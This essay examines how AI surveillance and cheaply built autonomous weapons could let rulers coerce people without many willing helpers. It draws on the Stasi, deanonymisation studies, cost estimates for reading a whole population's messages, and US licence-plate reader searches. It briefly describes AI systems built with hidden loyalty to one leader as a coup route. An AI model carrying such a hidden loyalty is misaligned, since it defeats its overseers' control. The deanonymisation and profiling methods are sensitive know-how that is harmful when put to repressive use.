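# AI surveillance and automated weapons production as sources of coercive power

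## Hard power and the people it depends on

Hard power is the ability to make people comply by force or the threat of it, as when police clear a square or an army occupies a town. Scholars of international relations also count economic inducement, but rulers fall back on force and threats when people at home stop obeying for other reasons. Rulers have always needed other people to exercise this power. Soldiers and police apply the force, while officers, clerks and informers find out where to apply it. Over the past few years, several researchers and the head of a leading AI company have argued that two technologies could make most of these people unnecessary: AI that reads and connects records about everyone, and weapons, such as armed drones, that take little human labour to build or operate.

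### Basic terms

Coercion is the use of force or threats to change what people do. If the police arrest the organisers of one march and thousands of sympathisers stay home from the next, the police have coerced those thousands without using force on them. No government can jail everybody who dislikes it, but it doesn't need to as long as people expect it to find out what they do and act on it.

States use surveillance to find out what people are doing. Targeted surveillance is watching particular people because of a prior suspicion about them, as when detectives get a warrant and tap a suspected smuggler's phone. Mass surveillance is collecting or analysing data on a whole population or a large group, without prior suspicion of each person. The US National Security Agency did this when it stored bulk domestic phone records showing who had called whom, when and for how long, for millions of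 Americans whom nobody suspected of anything. The definition includes analysis as well as collection because an agency can store far more than its staff can read. When people had to do the reading, most of what a state held on most citizens could go unread.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Israeli Harpy, an early example, circles over an area until it picks up a radar signal and then dives onto the radar. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if its pilot chooses the target.

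### Why one ruler needs many people

The idea that rulers depend on the people who serve them goes back at least to the middle of the sixteenth century, when Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, wrote his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* as a young man. He asked why whole nations put up with a tyrant who has no power except what they give him. His answer was partly habit and partly self-interest. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under those six, and six thousand hold posts under the six hundred. People at each level benefit from the arrangement and keep down those below them. La Boétie concluded that nobody needs to attack a tyrant, because he will fall as soon as enough people stop serving him.

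David Hume argued in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government* that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed always outnumber them and so have force on their side. He thought this was true even of despots with armies. A sultan of Egypt or an emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like cattle, he wrote, but he had to lead his own mamluks or praetorian guards "like men, by their opinion". A ruler can therefore use terror to govern without the consent of the many, but only if the people who carry it out are willing.

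In the twentieth century, the American political scientist Gene Sharp turned this idea into a practical method. *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) lists the sources of a ruler's power, including manpower, skills, material resources and the capacity to punish, and traces each one to people who could withhold their obedience. Critics have objected that Sharp makes obedience sound too much like a free choice, when a family threatened by the secret police has little choice. This is a good objection to Sharp's account of the general population, but a much weaker one to Hume's point that a ruler needs the willing support of his guards.

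Political scientists now tend to describe a ruler's dependence on others in terms of coalitions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper co-written by the philosopher William MacAskill, draws on the work of Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. They argue that even a dictator relies on a coalition of supporters to administer the state and prevent uprisings, and that those supporters can abandon or overthrow him if they are dissatisfied.

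### The Stasi in numbers

East Germany provides an unusually good measure of how many people it took to gather the knowledge that coercion depends on. Its Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, served as both secret police and intelligence service from 1950 to 1990. At its height it employed about 91,000 people. At the end of the regime it also had around 189,000 "unofficial collaborators", informers who passed on private information about the people around them. East Germany had a little over 16 million inhabitants, or roughly 180 for each Stasi employee and fewer than 60 for each employee or informer.

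The ratio is rough. The staff figure includes the ministry's foreign espionage arm and its guards, who did not spend their days watching East Germans, and most collaborators informed only on the side. But the count leaves out the ordinary police and party officials, who also reported on people. Still, at that ratio, a country of 340 million, about the population of the United States, would need some 1.9 million secret policemen and 3.9 million informers.

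Much of these people's work was clerical. Somebody had to steam open and read letters or listen to tapes of phone calls. Somebody else had to decide whether a remark about shortages was grumbling or opposition, then find the other files in which the same name came up. The ministry had to recruit, pay and monitor all these people, and each of them knew something about what the ministry was doing. Regular police, prison staff and border troops supplied most of the force. The regime still collapsed in 1989 and 1990, with the network in place. Economists have since used local differences in the density of informers to estimate how the spying affected the people it covered.

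### The argument in five steps

The worry about AI takes this history and removes a premise from it.

1. Coercing a population takes knowledge of whom to act against and force to do it.
2. Both have needed many people.
3. Those people could refuse, which limited rulers.
4. AI can do the analysts' work, and machines built with little labour can apply the force.
5. So whoever controls such systems can coerce with far fewer willing people, unless other checks replace refusal.

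The best-known statement comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of January 2026. Present-day autocracies, he writes, need humans to carry out their orders, and there are limits to how inhumane most humans are willing to be. An autocracy that ran on AI would have no such limit. The essay lists four tools of oppression:

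- fully autonomous weapons, in the form of drone swarms that could defeat an army or follow every citizen around;
- AI surveillance, which could read the world's communications and pick out people who disagree with the government even if they had never said so;
- AI propaganda, fitted to each person over months or years;
- strategic decision-making, a "virtual Bismarck" that would advise a government on how to use the other three.

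Of the four uses of AI that Amodei discusses, only surveillance and autonomous weapons bear directly on hard power. Propaganda changes what people want, so a ruler has less need to coerce them, and strategic advice multiplies whatever power its owner already has. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei calls domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate. He finds autonomous weapons and strategic advice harder to judge because democracies have a real use for them in their own defence. He worries that autonomous weapons could leave too few "fingers on the button", since a handful of people might operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

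Amodei has since returned to this point. In Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10 million drone army* (2026), he contrasts soldiers, who can question an unlawful command, with drones, which remove that judgement from the battlefield. His later essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* makes a more careful claim, that professionally trained humans are "more likely to object" to unlawful orders than a fully automated drone army would be. This version is better because it ranks people above obedient machines as a safeguard while leaving open how good a safeguard people have been.

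Others had made this argument before him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, begins by observing that even dictators rely on others, and that this "naturally distributes power throughout society". AI systems loyal to a single leader would end that reliance. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies the same idea to the economy. Large undertakings have needed large workforces, and whoever ran them had to persuade the workers that the undertaking was good, or at least acceptable. *Liberty by Design* adds the example of the whistleblower, an employee who complies with an illegal request and then tells the public. It also claims that most soldiers would never fire on civilians, even under a direct order.

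These works do not all argue for the same conclusion. Forethought writes about coups and about AI that surpasses top human experts at things like weapons design and strategy, and it says the risks it describes depend on AI much more advanced than what existed at the time of writing. 80,000 Hours covers wealth and control of information as well as force. Amodei writes about what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes as machines with Nobel-level ability across many fields that can build things on their own. The five steps make up a more modest claim than any of these. They require software that can do an analyst's job and weapons that need few people, and a government could have both without genius-level AI. They also apply to a ruler who is already in office and only wants to be harder to remove.

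### Where the steps could give way

Step 1 combines knowledge and force because neither does much alone. A regime that can use force but doesn't know whom to target has to punish whole districts. Loyal people then suffer along with the disloyal, so loyalty no longer keeps them safe. Even complete knowledge of the population gives a regime little coercive power if it can't act on it.

Step 3 does not follow directly from step 2, because a project can need many people without those people being able to stop it. 80,000 Hours cites the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, as an example of how much labour a big undertaking used to take. But most of those workers did not know they were helping to make an atomic bomb, so the need for their labour was no check on the project. The Stasi also depended on its staff, and it kept them at work for forty years. The people a ruler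 depends on can limit the ruler's power only if they understand enough of what they are part of, and if those who refuse are not simply ruined and replaced.

Step 4 involves two different technologies, which may not arrive together. If AI surveillance comes first, the ruler still depends on human police and soldiers, but can watch them as closely as everybody else and remove those whose loyalty is in doubt before they act. Refusing orders then becomes more dangerous. If automated weapons come first, the ruler can use force without relying on people who might hesitate, but has only a poor idea of whom to use it against.

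The "far fewer" in step 5 still leaves some people, because somebody has to keep the data centres running, repair the drones and supply the chips. Dependence may therefore shift from soldiers and informers to technicians and suppliers, who could also refuse, though there would be fewer of them and they would be easier to pay well. The last clause of the step also allows for other replacements: courts, legislatures, a rival power, or machines built to refuse unlawful orders. Forethought expects real pressure to build such machines, and does not think that AI systems will be slavishly loyal to leaders by default.

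### Who doubts it

The loudest critics have focused on Anthropic's motives. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, accuses the company of exaggerating dangers to win regulation that would hurt its competitors, and that David Sacks, who was advising President Trump on AI, made a similar charge of fearmongering. Anthropic does have commercial interests in how governments regulate AI, which is a reason to discount Amodei's confidence a little. But those interests are not evidence about whether soldiers refuse orders or whether software can read a million people's messages.

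80,000 Hours itself raises more useful doubts, listing reasons why power might stay spread out. Progress might depend less on very large training runs, so more companies could reach the frontier; AI that improves AI might stall, letting those behind catch up; commercial competition might give ordinary people equally good systems; and governments might become more transparent. Most of these reasons concern whether one company or country pulls far ahead. They would considerably weaken the argument that AI could lead to a world dictatorship, but they would do less to protect citizens whose government has bought the same surveillance systems and drones as every other government.

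Amodei considers two further objections, that nuclear weapons would deter conquest by drone and that defences will improve along with attacks. He answers the first by saying that powerful AI might find a way around the deterrent, or that someone might use surveillance and propaganda to take over a country without a nuclear response ever making sense. He answers the second by saying that only comparably powerful AI could supply the defences, so the outcome would depend on a balance of power. He gives little support for this, and it isn't obvious, since people have often found cheap ways to counter expensive weapons. He makes a stronger point next, that even if rival states balanced each other perfectly, each could still repress its own people, who would have no comparable AI to defend themselves with.

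### Who might hold the power

A great deal turns on who "whoever" is in step 5, because different holders start with different things.

A government in office has the most coercive power. It already commands an army and a police force, holds tax and health records, and can buy or compel what it lacks. But it has not been able to count on its people to obey illegal orders. Amodei ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the gravest case because it combines strength in AI with autocracy and an existing high-tech surveillance state. He ranks democracies that lead in AI second, because their safeguards against using the army and intelligence services on their own citizens have depended partly on how many people that would take, and AI tools need very few. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that his reasoning is strange. Amodei grants that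 the Chinese people are the most likely victims of Chinese repression, but the danger from China is part of his case for helping the US government develop new weapons technology.

A faction within the state, such as a group of officers, a security agency or a minister with a following, controls only part of the state and wants control of the rest. Its main obstacle has always been the armed units it doesn't control. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions where the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A faction that controlled enough autonomous weapons would have fewer people to win over and fewer who might give the plan away.

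A private company may have the best AI and a great deal of personal data, but, as Amodei says of his own industry, it lacks the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, and much of what it would have to build would be illegal or at least look very suspicious. He still suggests that AI companies publicly promise not to build or stockpile military hardware privately. Forethought rates the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to stage a coup. The route it fears most from them doesn't require a private army, because a company could hide a loyalty to its own chief in the systems it sells to someone else's army.

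## What an AI analyst does with data on a whole population

A state that wants to know what its people are doing has to gather records about them and interpret those records. Computers made gathering records cheap decades ago. Phone networks log which mast each handset connects to, banks log payments, and apps log locations, which brokers resell as commercial data (personal data that companies sell and governments can buy). Interpreting the records stayed expensive because people had to do most of the work.

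During the Vietnam War, the US Army monitored and infiltrated civil rights groups and anti-war demonstrations at home. It used some 1,500 agents and kept files on at least 100,000 people, according to *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, a 2026 legal analysis from Just Security. That is about 67 files per agent, and at the same rate, files on 50 million people would have taken 750,000 agents. The agents also collected the information, so the desk work alone would have taken fewer people, but the ratio shows why armies and police forces kept files on only a small minority.

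An AI analyst is an AI system that links records, reads messages, summarises a person's life and answers questions about it, as an intelligence analyst would. Nazzaro (2026), in *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears*, quotes two experts on what such systems change. Oliver Stephenson of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, says that surveillance used to be limited by collection and is now limited by analysis. David Bader, a computer scientist, says that profiling millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical and is now trivial. That overstates the change, because computers could sort billions of phone records by number and date long before language models existed, and ordinary statistics has done some of an analyst's work for more than ten years. But those earlier systems couldn't read a message and tell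 whether it was a joke or a plan.

### Linking records to one person

An analyst has to decide which records belong to the same person. Simple software can match records that share a name or a phone number, but much commercial data comes without names, and its sellers call it anonymous.

*Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues, 2013) is the best-known evidence that removing names from location data doesn't make it anonymous. It examined fifteen months of phone records from one and a half million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna that the phone had used. The study measured how many of these points somebody would need to know to single out one person's trail, and four were enough for 95% of people. Most people share a home district with thousands of others and a work district with thousands more, but hardly anyone shares both and also goes to the same dentist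 and the same football pitch on Sundays.

Critics replied that a million and a half people is a small sample, and that in a dataset covering a whole country, many more people might share the same four points. One estimate was that only about 1% of some 20 million people would be unique. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, tested this with three months of records on a million people. With three known points, the unique share fell from 98% in a sample of 100,000 to 93% in the full million. With four points, it was still 98% in the full million. When they applied the critics' method to the same data with two known points, it predicted that about 30% of the million would be unique, but the true figure was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who isn't unique shares their points with exactly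 one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

Farzanehfar and colleagues had to use a statistical model to extrapolate from one million people to 60 million. They estimated that four points would be enough to single out 93% of people. They also proved a lower bound that needs fewer assumptions, which is only 22% with four points but 87% with five. The gap between 22% and 93% makes it hard to present the higher figure as a fact about whole countries. It hardly matters to an intelligence agency, because an analyst who has narrowed 60 million trails to a handful needs only another point or two to single out one person.

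Putting a name to a unique location trail requires knowing, from another source, where the person was at a few of those times. *Mobile Network Data for Public Health*, a review of what phone records can be used for, describes an earlier result in which home and work addresses were enough to identify up to 35% of a network's users, using only the two masts that each phone used most. Governments are well placed to make such matches because tax offices commonly know where people live and who employs them.

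### Routines and associates

Once a trail is linked to a named person, an analyst can infer that person's pattern of life, meaning their routine of places, times and contacts. Farzanehfar and colleagues list what other researchers have predicted from location data alone: home and workplace, hours of sleep, income, age and gender, personality, friends, and where people like to socialise. Software can also detect a break in the routine, such as when a teacher's phone has been at home every Thursday evening for two years and is then regularly at a flat across town, even if nobody suspected the teacher of anything. Just Security points out that intelligence agencies were combining records in this way well before language models, using software that joined datasets on shared identifiers.

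An AI analyst can also infer a person's associates from the same records. Two phones that spend every night at one address probably belong to a household, and two that keep turning up together at different places probably belong to people who know each other. These inferences are difficult because strangers' movements can also overlap by coincidence. *Contrasting social and non-social sources of predictability in human mobility* compared how well one can predict a person's movements from those of other people. The movements of friends and acquaintances together contained up to 94% of the predictive information in the person's own history. The movements of strangers who happened to arrive at the same places at similar times contained up to 85%.

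The figure for strangers pools all of them, so no single fellow commuter looks much like a friend. Even so, someone who leaves their phone at home, or never shares data with any app, remains partly visible through data on the people around them. An analyst who treats being in the same place at the same time as proof of acquaintance will also draw many false links, each of which can cast suspicion on someone who only caught the same bus.

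### Reading what people write and say

Language models make the biggest difference with letters, phone calls and chat messages, which don't fit neatly into tables the way places, times and payments do. Older software could search a million messages for the word "march", but it would return messages about the month as well as plans for a protest. A language model can tell the two apart, note who else the writer mentions, and record what the writer seems to think of the government. It can do the same with speech once other software has transcribed it.

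An AI analyst can also infer things that nobody stated. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research in which a blogger complains about waiting for a hook turn on the way to work, mentions the price of something in size 34d, and remembers watching *Twin Peaks* after school. From this a model can infer that the blogger is a woman of 45 to 50 living in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. *Position* (2025), a paper on neglected privacy risks, says models can also infer occupation and ethnicity from ordinary conversation. It finds that only 5.8% of published work on privacy and language models studies such inference.

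The most careful measurements concern a harder task, identifying the person behind an anonymous account. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) took 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, whose identities could be checked because they had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the links, names and other direct identifiers, then gave the accounts to a language model with web search. It named 226 users (67%) correctly, named the wrong person 25 times, and declined to answer for most of the rest. Of the names it gave, 90% were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

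They also ran a larger test in the opposite direction, in which the system was given 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When the researchers set it to answer only when very confident, so that 99% of its matches were correct, it still found 45.1% of the accounts. An adapted version of an older method, which compares lists of attributes such as employer, city and programming language, found 0.1%. The older method found fewer because somebody first had to reduce the information about each person to a list, which left out most of what made them recognisable.

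The system was much better at identifying people who had written more. In another test, the researchers split each Reddit user's film comments into two halves and asked the system to match them. With nine in ten of its matches correct, it recovered 3.1% of users whose halves had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose halves shared ten or more. People who post rarely, about common subjects, are still hard to find.

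These success rates are probably too high for people who are trying to hide. Somebody who puts a LinkedIn address in a forum biography isn't trying to stay anonymous, and probably writes more freely about work and home. Lermen and colleagues accept this, but argue that the rate of wrong guesses should carry over to other users, which is plausible but very hard to check. The models may also have seen some of the same posts in training. In a test on genuinely redacted material, a set of interviews with scientists published by Anthropic, the system named 9 of 33 people apparently correctly and 2 wrongly, though the researchers had only their own judgement to confirm the matches. Lermen and colleagues also cite work in which even the best models struggled to identify people in anonymised court decisions.

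Chen and colleagues gave an AI agent a person's name and affiliation and had it collect all the public information it could find. More than 90% of the facts it returned were accurate, and each profile took under ten minutes and cost less than $3. The method assumes a starting point such as a Google Scholar page, and academics leave an unusually long public record, so a plumber with a common surname would be harder to profile. Conclusions also usually rest on several facts at once, so they are less likely to be right than any one fact. If five facts each have a 90% chance of being right, and the errors are independent, all five are right only 59% of the time.

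A model doesn't need to be cleverer than a good detective to do any of this. Lermen and colleagues say that their system uses the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the difference is the cost. Unlike these researchers, a government can often order a platform to disclose who owns an account, and it can combine tax files and phone records with public information. Re-identification from text is most useful to a government when the platform is in another country, or when a formal request would create a record that a court or journalist could find.

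### Ranking people and answering questions

An agency that has a profile of each person can rank the whole population and focus on the people at the top of the list. It doesn't have to decide in advance what to rank them by. Just Security gives examples of questions an analyst could ask a language model in plain words: who in this dataset holds "unAmerican" views, who is likely to join a protest against immigration enforcement, and who is likely to organise a rally against abortion.

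The same has happened with video. In *The Realities of AI Video Surveillance*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) cites a Financial Times report that older tools offered a few dozen preset searches, while new ones accept a description. An officer can search for two men handing a bag to each other, or a vehicle that has driven past the same spot several times. A European official told the newspaper that their country could now look for "behaviour, not objects". An unnamed official's enthusiasm is weak evidence of how accurate the results are, but officers can now run searches that the older tools did not allow.

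Asking questions in plain words can also introduce errors. An agency could in principle check how often a model correctly identifies people who organised a rally last year, but nobody can measure its error rate in identifying people with "unAmerican" views, because there is no agreed answer to who holds them. A model that goes along with the request will produce a list anyway. Models tend to be overconfident. Just Security cites a study of five language models that overestimated the probability that their own answers were correct by between 20% and 60%. Analysts may not correct for this, because they tend to trust a machine's output and have more to fear from ignoring a correct flag than from acting on a wrong one.

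Letting officials question the data in plain language may do more than any gain in accuracy to reduce the number of willing people that coercion requires. Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged* notes that human analysts used to be needed to read the contents of communications and answer sophisticated questions about where people go and what they do. A minister who wanted a list of likely protesters had to ask an agency, whose staff would then know about the request and could object or talk to a reporter. An official with direct access to an AI system can type the question without involving any staff.

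### What the reading would cost

Suppose a state wants to read everything that 100 million people say and write, at 20,000 words per person per day. At 250 words a minute, a human reader needs 80 minutes for each person's words and can cover six people in an eight-hour shift. The state would need about 17 million full-time readers working seven days a week, or one for every six people. At its height, the Stasi employed roughly one person for every 180 inhabitants.

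AI companies charge by the token, a fragment of a word. 20,000 English words come to about 27,000 tokens, which makes 2.7 trillion tokens a day for the whole population. In a March 2026 essay on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the price of a fairly good open model at 10 cents per million input tokens. At that price, the reading costs $270,000 a day, or about a quarter of a cent per person. *LLM API Pricing 2026* (2026), a price comparison from gentic.news, lists the cheapest capable models at 14 cents and some of the strongest at $5.

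| Price per million input tokens | Source of the price | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | Dwarkesh Patel | $270,000 | $99 million |
| $0.14 | gentic.news | $378,000 | $138 million |
| $5.00 | gentic.news | $13.5 million | $4.9 billion |

A large state could afford any of these, but it has no reason to use a $5 model to pick out trivial details such as someone's need for groceries.

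The calculation leaves out a lot, most importantly the difficulty of collecting the words. People have many of their conversations in kitchens and cars, where a state may have no microphone, and many of their messages are encrypted. Speech recognition adds to the cost and makes mistakes with dialect and background noise. Storing text is a smaller problem. At 20,000 words per person, or around 120 kilobytes, a day's text for the whole population would take up about 12 terabytes, though the original audio would take up far more.

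The model's output adds little to the cost. Willison, a software developer who tracks model prices, lists Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, at 10 cents per million input tokens and 40 cents per million output tokens. Writing a 200-token note on every person each day would cost $8,000. Supplying context costs more, because a remark may make sense only in light of last month's messages. If the system reread the past thirty days of messages every day, the lowest estimate would rise to about $8 million a day, although keeping running summaries would avoid most of that cost. These estimates also exclude the cost of paying people to check the results.

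Video costs much more to process than text. Patel estimates that processing one frame every ten seconds from 100 million American cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, some 300 times his lowest figure for text. He expects a given level of AI ability to become ten times cheaper every year, which would cut the cost to $300 million within two years, but this is an extrapolation that he doesn't support in detail. Full investigations are also expensive. The searches that Lermen and colleagues ran cost $1 to $4 a person, several hundred times as much as reading that person's words for a day. A state on a budget would therefore use a cheap model to read everyone's words and an expensive one to investigate the few people the cheap model flags. How well this works depends on how accurately the cheap model flags people.

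### Rare targets and false flags

Suppose 5,000 people in a country of 50 million are organising against the government, and a system detects 99% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everybody else. It flags 4,950 organisers and 499,950 other people, so fewer than 1% of its 504,900 flags are correct.

The cause is the base rate, the share of organisers in the population, which here is one in 10,000. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the share of organisers whom the system detects and *f* the share of other people whom it wrongly flags, then

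share of flags that are right = *b* × *d* ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

Raising *d*, the share of organisers flagged, from 99% to 100% barely changes how many of the flags are correct. Innocent people outnumber organisers so heavily that the proportion of correct flags depends almost entirely on *f*, the share of innocent people flagged. For even half of the flags to be correct, the system could wrongly flag only about one innocent person in 10,000.

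The figures of 99% and 1% are also generous. Work that Lermen and colleagues cite reports accuracies of 85% to 92% for inferring ordinary attributes from posts. A system that identified 90% of organisers and flagged 10% of everybody else would flag five million innocent people, and fewer than one flag in a thousand would be right. Training data is also a problem, because a police force can only use organisers it has already caught as examples.

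An AI system seems able to avoid most false accusations if it answers only when very confident. Lermen and colleagues estimated that if only one account in 10,000 had a true match, the same base rate as in the example, their system would still find about 9% of the true matches this way, and 90% of its answers would be right. At those rates, it would find about 450 of the 5,000 organisers and accuse only about 50 innocent people.

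But the estimate rests on 5,000 test accounts that had no match. At this base rate, a single false match among them would have pulled the estimated precision far below 90%, so there must have been none. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, zero errors in 5,000 trials is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.06%. In a population of 50 million, that rate would produce 30,000 false accusations. Lermen and colleagues call the conclusion a conjecture and warn that their measure varies a lot when matches are this rare. It is also easier to be sure that two accounts match than to be sure of somebody's political intentions, since there is always a fact about whether the same person wrote both accounts.

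Another remedy is to retest only the people whom the first test flagged. If the second test had the same error rates, about half of the remaining flags would be correct, and a third test of those still flagged would raise that to 99%. At $3 each, the price of a profile in Chen and colleagues' experiment, retesting all 504,900 people would cost about $1.5 million. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. A second model that reads the same messages will probably misread the same sarcastic remark, and its agreement with the first will look like confirmation.

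Flags of this quality are close to useless as grounds for action by a police force that has to treat people fairly. A 1% chance that a flagged person is an organiser doesn't justify a search, let alone an arrest. The police could use the list as a starting point for investigation, but at a day's work per name, 2,000 investigators would need a year to get through it, and they would spend most of that year investigating people who had done nothing.

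A ruler who doesn't mind being wrong can still use the list, because it shrinks the population to be watched by 99% and contains nearly all of the organisers. The government can cancel passports or block job applications for everyone on it with little effort and few officials. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six deployed surveillance and targeting systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, and note that governments in practice use vague thresholds of suspicion, which can take in protesters or an entire ethnic or religious minority. A government willing to treat a whole minority as suspect doesn't count the false positives as errors.

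The false flags don't remove the incentive to stay quiet either. Someone deciding whether to organise a protest cares how much it raises their own risk, not what share of all flags are right. In the example, that risk rises from 1% to 99%, a gap that punishing whole districts can't create. A system whose flags are mostly wrong can therefore still keep most loyal people safe and make most opponents afraid, provided people believe it works that way. Whether they then change their behaviour is a separate question, on which there is evidence from real regimes.

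Errors do the ruler some harm over time. If the system ran a fresh check every month and made independent mistakes, 45% of innocent people would be falsely flagged at least once within five years, and people would start to doubt that loyalty protects them. In practice, the mistakes would probably fall repeatedly on the same people, those who look most like organisers in the data, such as union officials, student leaders, journalists and the relatives of exiles. This would help the ruler, because everybody else could go on believing that the system only flags people who have done something to warrant it.

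## Systems that track movement today

An AI analyst needs data, and governments already hold many records of where people go. The best-documented tracking systems are the licence-plate readers that American police use, because journalists and campaigners have obtained logs of millions of searches. Much less is public about the phone-location data that US agencies buy. Outsiders rely on procurement tenders, leaks and officials' boasts to piece together how police track movement in Chinese cities.

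### Licence-plate readers in the United States

A licence-plate reader is a camera system that records the plate, place and time of each passing vehicle in a searchable database. The largest American supplier is Flock Safety, an Atlanta company founded in 2017, whose cameras also record a vehicle's make, model and colour. Police departments buy most of the cameras, but businesses and residents' associations also have them and can let the police search their records. An analyst can look up a plate's owner in the vehicle register, though the owner is not always the driver. Phone location trails are harder to link to a person because the analyst has to work out whose phone it is.

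Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026) gives three counts of Flock's cameras: over 120,000 according to the company, about 110,000 on a map that volunteers maintain, and as many as 175,000 on a private researcher's list. DeFlock The USA's *Flock’s Camera Count Was Roughly Right* (2026) explains most of the disagreement. It found 123,638 cameras in service in the researcher's data, and the higher figure includes devices that were never built. DeFlock campaigns against the cameras, so it has no reason to understate the number.

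Early plate readers let an officer look up a plate, or put it on a "hot list" and get an alert when a camera detected it. Flock's software also lets officers search without a plate, using features such as colour or bumper stickers, Jacobs reports in *Dozens of police officers accused of using license plate cameras*. Have I Been Flocked, a site that compiles the system's search logs, tracks a function called FreeForm that searches for vehicles and people. After a "No Kings" protest against the Trump administration in June 2025, police in Tempe, Arizona, apparently searched for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Many bumper stickers are political, so a similar search could in principle list the cars of a candidate's supporters.

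The ACLU, a civil-liberties organisation that campaigns against Flock, describes another function that analyses driving patterns and flags vehicles whose movements look suspicious. If it works, police will no longer need a suspect or even a description to begin a search, and a system that helped with targeted surveillance will be doing mass surveillance. But the ACLU's account is a critic's interpretation of the company's announcements, and it doesn't include any indication of how often the flags are right. The ACLU also objects that Flock is linking its plate data to data brokers' files, which would add commercial data to each vehicle's record.

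The known errors are individual cases. The Flaw's *Surveillance Technologies* describes one in which a federal judge approved a $35,000 settlement between a man named Upchurch and the officer who arrested him, and reportedly blamed Flock for the mistake. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (Ingraham, 2026), compiled for the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, lists more than 100 incidents, including wrongful stops and detentions. These cases don't give an error rate, but according to The Flaw the network scans twenty billion vehicles a month, so misreading one scan in a million would produce 20,000 errors a month. Most of those would do no harm, because the misread plate wouldn't match a wanted car.

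### Who can search the network

Flock encourages its customers to share data with each other, and most do. EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches that over 3,900 agencies ran between December 2024 and October 2025. Police in Lubbock, Texas, checked one Tennessee plate against 5,966 camera networks at once.

KCUR's *Flock data from Kansas City, Kansas, got searched 1 million times* (2026) found almost 1.1 million queries of that city's police data. Police in Houston and Dallas and the California Highway Patrol made 198,000 of them. A nationwide search appears in the log of every network it touches, so the city's total mostly counts searches for cars that may never have been there. The queries do show that thousands of outside agencies can look up a Kansas driver without asking anyone in Kansas.

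Some police agencies search Flock's national database without buying cameras. *Arizona police access Flock’s national database for free, and with no contract*, by the non-profit newsroom AZCIR, reports more than 110,000 searches by Arizona agencies that had no paid contract. Phoenix accounted for over 100,000 of these. Its police chief had signed a no-cost agreement in 2021 that never went to the city council, and the department kept searching for months after the agreement expired.

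Officers have to type a reason for each search, but a word or two is usually enough. In about 20% of the searches that EFF reviewed, officers gave only a vague reason, such as "investigation" or "query". In a later analysis, EFF found that school police in Buford, Georgia, ran more than 375 searches in fifteen months to check whether pupils lived in the district. It also found that officers at 26 agencies used the system for noise complaints.

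Officers have also used plate readers for personal reasons. Jacobs cites a Washington Post review that found at least 50 officers accused of misusing them, often to track women they knew; 46 of the cases involved Flock. One Georgia police chief made hundreds of queries about a woman's car over more than a year. By the end of July 2026, Georgia had arrested at least 20 officials over such misuse, according to Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* (2026). Flock replies that misuse is a small fraction of all searches and that culprits can be caught through its logs. The police chief was caught this way, but only after the woman confronted him. He could track her alone, whereas following somebody for a year used to take a team of officers, any of whom might have asked what it was for.

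### Searches for protesters and migrants

More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests in the ten months that EFF examined. Tulsa's police logged at least 38, covering demonstrations against deportation raids, against the president and in support of a pro-Palestinian activist. These were a tiny share of the 12 million searches, and some were meant to protect the marchers, such as the 22 that an officer in Wichita ran after a tip about someone causing harm during protests. The true number of protest-related searches is probably higher, since EFF could only count those whose stated reason mentioned a protest.

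The searches that come closest to tracking a political group concerned Direct Action Everywhere, an animal-rights organisation that uses civil disobedience. The California Highway Patrol logged dozens of these searches on one day in May 2025. The organisation says its members were driving that day from their annual gathering to a protest site they had kept secret. The group sometimes breaks the law, so the police may have expected a crime, but they could still follow its members across the state without a warrant.

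Immigration enforcement shows how a network that local governments built for one purpose can be used for another. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the federal agency that arrests and deports people, had no formal agreement with Flock. But the news site 404 Media, cited by EFF, counted more than 4,000 lookups that local and state police made for federal agencies or with a possible immigration focus. Researchers at the University of Washington (2025) found that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had opened their data directly to the Border Patrol, which also appeared to have "back door" access to the data of at least ten agencies that had not agreed to it. Flock says it has since paused the Border Patrol's access, but local officers can still run searches as a favour. *Flock cameras provide ICE with new deportation tool* (Giaritelli, 2026) reports that more than 2,300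 police departments assist ICE.

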